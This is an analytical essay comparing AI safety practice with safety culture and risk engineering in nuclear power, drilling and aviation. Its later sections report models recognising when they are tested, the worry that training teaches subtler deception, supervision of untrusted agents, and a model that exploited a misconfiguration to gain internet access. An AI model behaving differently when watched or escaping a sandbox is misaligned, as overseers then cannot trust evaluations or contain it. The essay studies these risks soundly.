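The commenter on aviation also warned Arnold that copying practices could do harm. The commenter argued that if the imported practices are very expensive, don't fit the work, or can't be rehearsed by simulating failures, the "default and expected outcome" is normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has yet happened as a result.

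The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several earlier flights hot gas had damaged them, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers studied the damage and decided there was enough margin to fly again, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. In January 1986 the shuttle took off in unusual cold, a seal failed and seven people died. Kroll and colleagues stress that some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk. In Vaughan's account, social, economic and political conditions had obscured it, so that a warning sign came to look normal.

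The comment concerns a standard that is wrong for the work from the start, whereas NASA had a good standard and people drifted away from it. Suppose an AI developer copies management of change and requires two reviewers to approve every change to a model. The reviewers receive dozens of changes each week and have no theory for predicting which ones are dangerous. They read carefully at first but find nothing they can object to, and after a few months they sign without reading. No harm follows, and they go on to sign a change that an attentive person would have questioned.

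Something like this happens even where the rules do fit. Another of Arnold's readers describes a laboratory that handled the COVID virus, where the reader's wife worked. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, yet when a protective suit signalled that its filter or battery needed replacing, people decided it could wait. The story is second-hand, but the reader gives the same explanation as Vaughan, that nothing bad had happened before. People in biology told Arnold that some of their rules are stricter than the danger warrants, such as having to wash one's hands for 15 minutes after a spill. He suggests separating the rules that matter from those that exist to protect the institution from blame, so that staff don't learn to ignore both.

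The warning remains a prediction, since neither Arnold nor his commenters cite an AI company where it has come true. It applies mainly to routines that require people to make judgements they cannot make. A cord that staff can pull to stop a training run when the output turns foul is easy to set up and suits the work, and they can practise using it.

### The engineer's risk matrix

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer applies the oil industry's standard of proof to AI numerically. The essay appeared in a series that presents its contributors' own views. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that opposes building AI smarter than humans under present conditions.

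Refineries sort their dangers on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Engineers estimate the chance of each event in a year, usually only to the nearest power of ten. In one engineer's invented examples, the chance each year is 1 in 10 that a valve scalds a worker and 1 in 10,000 that a gas leak poisons an operator. The grid is coloured to show how the company should respond to each risk. It may tolerate an orange risk for a while as it arranges repairs, but it may have to shut the plant if it cannot reduce a red one.

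A well-run American company routinely accepts, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. That is about the average American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go. Companies add several layers of protection where an accident could poison a city, and a mature industry does not begin an operation unless it can show that the operation is safe enough.

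The engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI and uses the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts as its likelihood, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording. He compares this with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton is said to have set during the Manhattan Project, which was to leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five per cent is more than 16,000 times as high. The engineer writes that a risk of that size in a mature industry would bring "an immediate and urgent halt to operations".

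He warns against taking the comparison at face value. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unstated period, not one project in one year, and it leaves out the benefits of AI. If a 5 per cent risk were spread evenly over a hundred years and five companies, each company's share would be 1 in 10,000 per year. A refinery would accept that level of risk for the death of one worker, but here it is the risk of killing everyone, and it is still more than 30 times Compton's limit.

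A risk matrix also leaves out benefits, which is a harder problem to deal with. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases might accept a risk that would be absurd to take for petrol. But unlike astronauts, who volunteer, most of the people who would bear the risk from AI have had no say in it.

The survey median is the weakest number. A refinery's estimates draw on years of records and detailed models of how accidents happen, and Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the air would burn. The survey collected opinions, which the engineer acknowledges vary widely on this question. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can use the same matrix and see no reason to stop.

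His argument doesn't need the survey, though. In the industries he describes, the operator has to show that a dangerous process is safe before starting it, and not knowing the odds is a reason not to start. He also says that AI developers may be making their ignorance worse. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices at once, while a flat spare is a hidden failure until somebody needs it. Developers test models in staged situations that invite deception. Training a model to pass those tests may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

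The claim that a mature industry would stop is partly an ideal. In a footnote, the engineer says that companies usually try everything else before shutting down, often including motivated reasoning. His own remedies would not meet Compton's standard either. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best case leaves a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Refineries tell decision-makers how much risk will remain after all planned precautions, and he knows of no major AI company that has published such a figure.

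## The case that safety culture is overrated in its home industries

People who want AI developers to copy nuclear power's safety practices, and people who doubt that they can, usually agree that the practices work in nuclear power. Some sociologists have questioned this for forty years. Containment, regulators and a design that hardly changes may also explain a good safety record. The sociologist John Downer thinks stable design explains much of the reliability of airliners.

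### Normal accidents

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that two disagreeing pressure gauges added to the confusion. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

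The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around accidents like this one in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that they are bound to happen eventually in any system with two properties:

- Interactive complexity. Parts of the system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see directly.
- Tight coupling. Steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone has worked out what it is.

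A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents normal because they come from the way the system ordinarily works, even if they are rare. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held a week later. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

A careful staff cannot remove interactive complexity or tight coupling, and an extra safety device adds one more part that can interact with the others. Perrow also thought that the two properties require opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but a tightly coupled process needs central control because there is no time to argue. He didn't believe an organisation could provide both, and he concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

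### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that seemed to combine central control with local decision-making, and they thought culture made this possible. Leaders set the goals and train everyone in the same assumptions, then leave many decisions to the people nearest the problem. A sailor who has absorbed those assumptions can stop a landing on an aircraft carrier without asking, because the captain would have given the same order. These organisations also rely on constant training, simulation and backup equipment. If they are right, rules cannot replace culture.

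In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey argues that high-reliability theory has done badly in tests and that its supporters keep adjusting it. When an organisation with the right traits has an accident anyway, she writes, they blame poor management or change the criteria. Early versions of the theory ruled out learning by trial and error, but later ones recommended it. She also cites a study of two nuclear plants that pursued reliability by organising their work in quite different ways. A manager who wants to copy a high-reliability organisation would have to guess which traits matter.

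Perrow's theory is just as hard to disprove, because he can say of any plant with a clean record that its accident hasn't happened yet. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, think both sides neglect time. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. It has a 99.6 per cent chance of running for forty years without one, but among 400 such reactors the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 80 per cent. A visitor to one plant may see high reliability even though the industry as a whole will probably have an accident.

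Reliability may also decline gradually through the normalisation of deviance. People take shortcuts around the written procedure for years without trouble, because the parts of the organisation depend little on one another from day to day. Then an emergency requires everyone to follow the procedure exactly and together, and they are out of practice. On this account, a good culture slows the decline, and Perrow's theory describes what happens when the decline has gone too far.

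### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, none of which has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. On that record, the forces that handle them look like an ideal high-reliability organisation. Sagan obtained secret files through freedom-of-information requests and in 1993 published his findings, which Silbey recounts.

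During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warning radars faced the Soviet Union and could not have detected a launch from Cuba. The safety rules relied on at least two people having to act before a weapon could go off, but aircraft took off with armed weapons that one pilot could have detonated alone. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four thermonuclear bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris. Planners had imagined at least ten ways a single failure might lead to an accidental detonation, and none resembled this crash.

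The bomber was in the air because the United States kept armed bombers flying as a backup to its missiles and submarines, so that it could retaliate after any attack. This redundancy was meant to make the deterrent more reliable, but it also put more nuclear weapons on planes that could crash.

Sagan also found that officers did not learn from one incident to the next. Rival services kept information from each other, and people feared publicity. This failure to learn is stronger evidence against the high-reliability school than the crash itself, because the school's members put so much weight on learning from near misses.

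It is harder to say why no weapon exploded. Silbey says that only chance prevented it in the crises. At Thule, however, engineers had designed the bombs to withstand the heat and pressure of a crash, and this also helped. Similarly, Three Mile Island's operators misread the accident for hours, yet the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Both cases suggest that good hardware can make up for a lot of human failure.

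### What the surveys found

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports the most thorough measurement of safety culture in nuclear power. In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each American nuclear site to fill in an online survey. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of those operating. The final version of the survey had 60 statements, including one about not being afraid to report a mistake, and workers rated their agreement with each on a scale of 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

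They then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and in 2011. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative figure means sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
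| Safety complaints made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to wider organisational problems | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The survey scores do seem to be related to the records, but the relationship is modest. The correlation of −0.37 with emergency shutdowns means that survey scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in shutdowns between sites.

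Some of the measures also overlap with the survey's questions. A questioning attitude, the survey trait with the most consistent link, was associated with fewer complaints to the regulator. But a complaint, like a survey answer, is a worker's opinion of how the site handles safety. Inspectors also record organisational problems that are close to what people mean by a poor safety culture. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence because measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

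Morrow and colleagues say they cannot show that culture caused the results. The survey began halfway through 2010, so workers at a site that had already had several shutdowns may have rated its culture lower because of them. An old plant or a tight budget could also lower the scores and raise the number of faults. Two of the researchers worked for the US nuclear regulator and the third for INPO. Both organizations promote safety culture, but the researchers' caution suggests that this did not distort their conclusions.

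Results from other industries are similar. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis of 11 studies, in which Beus and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.24 between injury rates and safety climate, which is roughly what such surveys measure. Evidence from offshore oil and gas is thinner. A study of 13 installations found correlations in the expected direction, but with so few installations none was statistically significant.

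### From minor events to disasters

None of the 63 sites had a meltdown in 2010 or 2011, so no survey of them could have shown whether safety culture prevents meltdowns. Morrow and colleagues used minor events because there are enough of them to count. Their findings apply to disasters only if the same weaknesses cause minor events and disasters.

Minor events and serious accidents sometimes share causes. A plant where people ignore faulty valves will probably have more shutdowns and a higher chance of something worse. But an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, when the company's injury rates were improving. Silbey writes that BP relied heavily on those rates and wrongly believed it was also controlling the risks in its design and management. In the nuclear survey, too, the staff accident rate was the one measure that had no significant link with the overall culture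 score in either year. That supports the distinction between worker safety and process safety, but it also shows how much it matters which minor events are counted.

A disaster may also have a cause that no minor event reveals. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded through more than six inches of carbon steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, yet Constance Perin, whose research Silbey cites, found that no engineer had considered that deposits from the leaks could corrode the vessel.

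### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its backup generators started, but a tsunami then flooded most of them. The waves were far higher than the plant was designed to withstand. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

Fukushima challenges the belief that safety culture protects reactors. When the accident happened, Japan had decades of experience with nuclear power and good models of heat and water, and the IAEA had been urging safety culture on the industry for twenty years. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), claimed that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami.

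Japan's parliament set up NAIIC, the first independent commission in its history, to investigate the Fukushima accident. The commission rejected TEPCO's claim and called the accident "clearly 'man-made'", according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). It found that the regulators and TEPCO's managers had several chances to act but deliberately put off decisions.

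Supporters of safety culture see the Fukushima accident as proof that they were right. A committee of the U.S. National Academies concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important contributing factor. Nobody had asked the committee to study culture, but it thought the subject too important to leave out.

A sceptic can ask what "culture" adds to the commission's finding. If a weak safety culture means only that managers and regulators put off decisions about tsunami risk, it cannot also explain why they did. To be a cause, it would have to be something an assessor could have detected in 2010. A staff survey might well have missed it. Operators did not decide how high a wave the plant should withstand, so they could have said truthfully that they followed procedures, reported mistakes and trusted their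 supervisors.

Fukushima also shows the limits of a process model. Engineers can use one to calculate what a ten-metre wave will do to a generator in a basement, but not whether to expect such a wave. For that they need evidence about past tsunamis and a decision about how much safety margin is worth paying for. TEPCO's managers had a financial interest in that decision, because a higher wave estimate would have meant expensive work.

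### Critics of the concept

Silbey found no mentions of safety culture in newspapers or academic journals before 1980, about 570 in the 1990s, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. She connects this growth with deregulation. For most of the twentieth century, regulators, courts, trade unions and insurers all had reasons to make companies prevent accidents. In her view, talk of safety culture spread as governments weakened those checks, and it put responsibility back on individuals, often the workers with the least authority.

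One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in safety culture between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide had a similar accident at a sister plant in West Virginia. Inspectors had declared the American plant in good working order, but after the accident they cited hundreds of long-standing violations.

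Silbey argues that the literature's biggest omission is power and conflicting interests. Workers often know about a danger but cannot persuade their managers to believe them. A company that treats this as a problem of attitudes may train the workers to speak up but do nothing to change the managers.

Her own evidence shows that the concept doesn't have to be used this way. The panel that investigated BP after the Texas City explosion mentioned safety culture more than 390 times in about 150 pages and held the company's board responsible. BP had named tired workers as a root cause. The panel replied that they were tired because the company relied on routine overtime when it could have hired more people.

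Other critics object to the concept itself. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers lose analytical rigour when they reduce culture to the part that concerns safety. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll and colleagues apply Silbey's argument to AI and warn developers not to treat culture as an operating system that engineers can install. They write that a culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but that the pilot's decision stands only if the airline has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

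Appointing an official critic has the same problem. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as an exercise. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The engineers who warned about the cold before the Challenger launch lacked that influence.

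The paper does describe one arrangement that works, from the teams that keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. A service that may be down 0.1 per cent of the time has about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used those up, the company holds back new features until the service is stable. Executives can overrule this, but the teams deliberately make that difficult. Engineers don't have to win an argument about safety each time, because the company has already committed to the rule.

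An error budget suits a website, which can fail for a few minutes and recover. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that error budgets are meant to achieve an acceptable amount of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether. Companies also have a business reason to keep websites reliable. Where safety conflicts with profit, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure to be safe will have to come from outside the company, for example from regulators.

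### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of safety culture can point out that investigators keep tracing accidents to management. After Three Mile Island, the US regulator's own inquiry concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". Containment may have saved the public there, but somebody had to insist on building and maintaining it. The survey results also support the defenders, and a modest effect would be worth having where one accident can ruin a region. Even Kroll and colleagues recommend many usual practices, such as investigating near misses and rehearsing emergencies, provided that people with authority act on what they learn.

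Some defenders claim more than this. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who advise organisations on safety culture, write that there is empirical evidence that performance improves as safety culture improves. One of the studies they cite, the nuclear survey, measured each site's culture only once, so it could not have detected any improvement.

There is less evidence about how to create a good safety culture than about how to measure one. A literature review that PNNL, a US government laboratory, prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ends by calling for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen their safety cultures. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, credits the NRC with repeatedly restoring a good culture at power plants, but says that too many of the NRC's own staff fear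 reprisals. If the agency that judges other organisations' cultures has trouble with its own, an AI developer should not expect a training course to create a good one.

On this evidence, safety culture probably helps somewhat in running a plant day to day. We don't know whether it prevents disasters, and the hardware and the regulator may matter more.

### Weaknesses that AI shares with reactors and rigs

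Some of the reasons people give for treating AI as a special case also apply to nuclear power. AI developers have to decide which dangers to test for before they know which ones are real. TEPCO had to decide how large a wave to prepare for, and reactor physics did not determine the height. In both cases, an organisation can meet its own standard and still be unprepared for what happens, and the people who set the standard may save money by setting it low.

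AI developers, like nuclear operators, have to judge the risk of a catastrophe from smaller failures. The results at Texas City show that an industry with long records can still measure the wrong thing.

Unplanned interactions are another shared problem. Williams and Yampolskiy expect more normal accidents as AI takes on a larger role in other systems, because the people running those systems will understand them less well. AI may be worse than a reactor, since agents that act on thousands of computers at once leave little time to intervene. But this is the same problem Perrow described in 1984, and some of the remedies are familiar, such as adding delays and keeping systems separate.

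Managers in other fields can also explain away a bad test result. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that higher interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed. Its staff had a working model and a correct warning, so a lack of either cannot fully explain why an AI developer ignores a danger.

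Nuclear power has these weaknesses too, so critics of borrowing its safety culture cannot treat them as peculiar to AI, nor can advocates claim that the nuclear industry has cured them. But nuclear engineers still have an advantage over AI developers, because once someone at a plant asks about a higher wave, they can calculate how far the water would reach and which generators it would flood, and then move the generators.

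## Failure modes without a physical model of the process

Drillers, like nuclear engineers, can calculate dangers in advance, and the calculation for the most basic danger in a well is one line of arithmetic. AI developers have no comparable calculation for the dangers that worry them most. How much they lose by not having one depends on how a drilling crew uses the arithmetic.

### What a drilling crew knows beforehand

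Rock deep underground can hold oil and gas at high pressure. A crew keeps them out of the well by filling it with mud, a heavy mixture of liquid and minerals that presses back on the rock. The mud's pressure at the bottom, in pounds per square inch (psi), is:

pressure = 0.052 × density × depth

Density is in pounds per gallon and depth is in vertical feet. The 0.052 only converts units. A column of mud one foot high with a one-square-inch base has a volume of 12 cubic inches. A US gallon is 231 cubic inches, so the column contains 12/231, or about 0.052, of a gallon.

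A hypothetical well is 13,000 feet deep, and the pressure in the rock at the bottom is 9,000 psi. Mud weighing 14 pounds per gallon exerts 0.052 × 14 × 13,000 = 9,464 psi, which is 464 psi more than needed to keep the gas in the rock. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces the top 8,000 feet of mud with seawater, which weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon. This reduces the pressure by 0.052 × (14 − 8.6) × 8,000 = 2,246 psi. The remaining 7,218 psi is 1,782 psi less than the pressure in the rock, so only the cement at the bottom now keeps gas from flowing into the well.

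The same formula shows that the spare pressure runs out after about 1,650 feet of seawater. The crew also uses it to plan a test of the cement. They deliberately reduce the pressure, shut the well and watch a gauge at the top of a pipe. They know before the test starts that the gauge will stay at zero if the cement is sound and climb towards 1,782 psi if it leaks.

In real wells, crews have to estimate the pressure in the rock, and mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains into it. But even if the estimate is off by 200 psi, a reading of 900 psi still fails the test. A junior worker who sees 900 on the gauge doesn't need seniority or good instincts to object, because the calculated reading for sound cement is zero.

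### Eight steps of critical-systems engineering

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. Its example is an aircraft's autopilot, but the steps also apply to an offshore well or a nuclear reactor.

| Step | Well or reactor | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | Rock pressure, water depth, weather, a trained crew | Largely unknown, because customers decide where to use the model |
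| State what the system must do | Keep the gas in until the company wants it, or deliver steady heat | Help with almost any request |
| Analyse the hazards | Gas enters the well, or the core overheats | A list of feared uses and behaviours, which may be incomplete |
| Set safety requirements | Mud pressure must stay above rock pressure | Capability thresholds, usually with no permitted failure rate |
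| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Engineers match each hazard to a requirement, look for hazards that the remedies create, and repeat | Reviewers can check only the hazards that somebody has listed |
| Specify how the system works | Drawings, mud density, cement recipe | Training produces the workings, and nobody writes them down |
| Verify that it works that way | Tests and inspections with predicted results | Tests of the model's output on a sample of inputs |
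| Argue the whole case for safety | Rests on the steps above | Rests on the steps above |

Every step is difficult for a general-purpose model, but for two unrelated reasons. The steps from describing the environment to checking the requirements fail because the developer sells a component that thousands of customers will use differently, and hazards lie in the surroundings as much as in the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. The regulator would not judge whether code is safe without knowing which aircraft it will fly.

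Long (2026), writing from a university group that studies safety assurance, describes the same practice in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, state the conditions in which people will use it, and usually argue only about intended use. The selling point of a general-purpose model is that its use is not limited to such conditions, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could specify the work a really capable one would do.

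Customers can fix much of this problem by using the model for a narrower task. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can describe its wards, list the ways a wrong summary could hurt a patient and set a limit on errors. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave this work to the companies that build applications and have frontier developers analyse representative uses as well as catastrophic ones. Nuclear engineers cope with an endless range of possible events by choosing a design basis, the worst conditions that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be hard to list a set of such events for AI that covers enough of what could happen.

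Engineers normally show that software is correct by understanding what it does in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for behaviour that a machine has learned. AI developers therefore rely on random tests and red-teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give "very low confidence". Critical systems may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and nobody can establish such a low rate by observation alone. Engineers justify it by combining limited tests with a theory of why the results will hold elsewhere, but AI evaluation lacks such a theory.

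OpenAI encountered this problem in the summer of 2026, when its staff began using a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. It concluded that iterative deployment is valuable. An engineer might equally conclude that the original tests had measured the wrong things and that nobody had been able to tell beforehand.

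Aviation also shows that a perfect understanding of a machine's internals would settle little. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that the software met its requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had not dealt with the danger posed by a single faulty sensor. Even if researchers fully understood how a neural network works, developers would still have to work out what to require of it.

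### What scaling laws predict

AI developers do have a quantitative law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase when they used the power efficiently. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

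Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but loss is an average over a vast amount of text. A change that made a model deceive its user in one conversation out of 10,000 would hardly move it. Developers then train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and that training shapes much of the behaviour people worry about. Unlike the formula for mud pressure, which predicts a quantity that workers' lives depend on, scaling laws predict one that merely tends to improve as models become more capable.

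In late 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, together with other evaluations. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step. When deciding whether to let a model past the lowest limit, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what it does, which the company says gets harder as models improve. Perplexity would therefore help decide when a company must produce evidence of safety, but would not be that evidence itself.

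### Models that recognise a test

AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, whereas the cement in an offshore well cannot. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Given one example of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the study's human comparison group. The models in that study are more than a year old.

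The 83 per cent figure measures only recognition of a test, not better behaviour during it, but recognition is enough to weaken the evidence. Suppose a developer watches a model complete 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised action. This supports an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of unauthorised actions in real work only if the model behaves the same way there. Testers usually worry that conditions will change between the test and use, and one condition that may change is the model's own guess about whether it is being tested.

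Nuclear plant staff may be more careful while an inspector is watching, much as a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But the inspector can also measure a valve, whose condition doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes new OpenAI training guidelines under which developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work stops. This treats recognition as a hazard to measure, but a developer would still have to decide how much of it is too much.

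### Analysing the controls instead of the machine

Some safety engineers think developers can make a lot of progress on safety without understanding how a model works internally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson helped develop for industries such as aviation and rail. Analysts use it to identify how accidents could arise from the way people and machines control one another.

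The method has four stages, which are easiest to follow on a rig.

1. Analysts list the losses that they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous states that lead to them, such as gas rising up the well.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The driller, for example, can close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, and sees pressure readings.
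3. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe. The driller might not close the valves at all, might close them on a joint of pipe too thick to cut, might close them too late, or might reopen them too soon.
4. They ask why each of these might happen. A driller may close the valves too late because he believes the well is stable.

An AI company has its own controls, such as filters, monitors, reviewers and people with the authority to switch a system off. Mylius applied STPA, a systematic method of finding hazards, to a published sketch of how a developer might supervise an untrusted AI agent. One cause of failure he found was pressure to finish research, which could make staff slow to shut the agent down. The shutdown plan did not account for this, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. He notes that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions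 with experts but no systematic method of finding hazards.

STPA does not have to be expensive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that evidence comes from ordinary software, and Mylius's own demonstration was only on paper. Nobody has yet compared a list of hazards from STPA with what later went wrong at an AI company. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, which would save money but would mean relying partly on AI to list the ways AI can fail.

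The lack of a physical model becomes a problem again in STPA's fourth stage. STPA can show that a driller's false picture of the well would lead to a blowout, but the driller needs pressure readings and the mud formula to find out whether the picture is false. A team at an AI company gets its picture of its model largely from evaluations, and Mylius's scheme feeds evaluation results into the analysis to check that picture. If the model behaves differently during evaluations than in use, the picture is wrong. STPA can usefully show the team that everything depends on this picture, but it can't correct it.

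### Probabilities in bands

Nuclear engineers quantify hazards with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that AI developers can't simply copy this calculation, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and a capable AI system can fail in ways that no diagram shows. They compare the task to assessing a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

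One method of AI risk assessment starts from the system's properties instead of its parts. Assessors go through what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from each property to possible harm, and back from each kind of harm to the properties that would make it possible. They then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, usually a power of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

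*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, calls the approach robust and defensible, and says that classical risk assessment works where people can name most failure modes in advance. Searching by property should turn up dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss, but it can't assign a probability to a danger no assessor has thought of.

The bands show the uncertainty in each estimate, and multiplying them widens it. If a path to disaster has three steps, each with a chance of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the chance of all three is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The high end might justify stopping a project even if the low end does not. Refineries use equally wide bands, but their engineers can check many of them against records. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to check bands against test results where these exist. Without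 test results, the band records an expert's judgement.

Even then, estimating the risk of each step on the path to failure improves arguments between colleagues. Someone who thinks a launch is too dangerous can point to the step where the official estimate looks too low, and the other side has to defend that estimate. But neither side has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### Limits outside the model

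Engineers define a reactor's safe region by a few outside measurements, such as temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, and a simple, separate system shuts the reactor down if any of them leaves that region. The system doesn't need to track every fuel rod. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same arrangement for AI. Since engineers can't verify the model, they should verify a guard that sits between the model and the world. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise developers' frameworks for relying on red-teaming and on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

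This is the most promising of the replies, because the strongest safety arguments in engineering often don't depend on the machine's details. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the unfounded fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. Pointing out that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material is far more convincing than calculating how unlikely such an explosion is. The AI equivalent would be a computer with no connection to the outside world.

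OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the network. Teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it now also monitors its frontier models in most settings.

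The barriers have proved hard to build. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the new safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. These are flaws in ordinary software and networks, which engineers understand and can repair much more easily than a model's motives.

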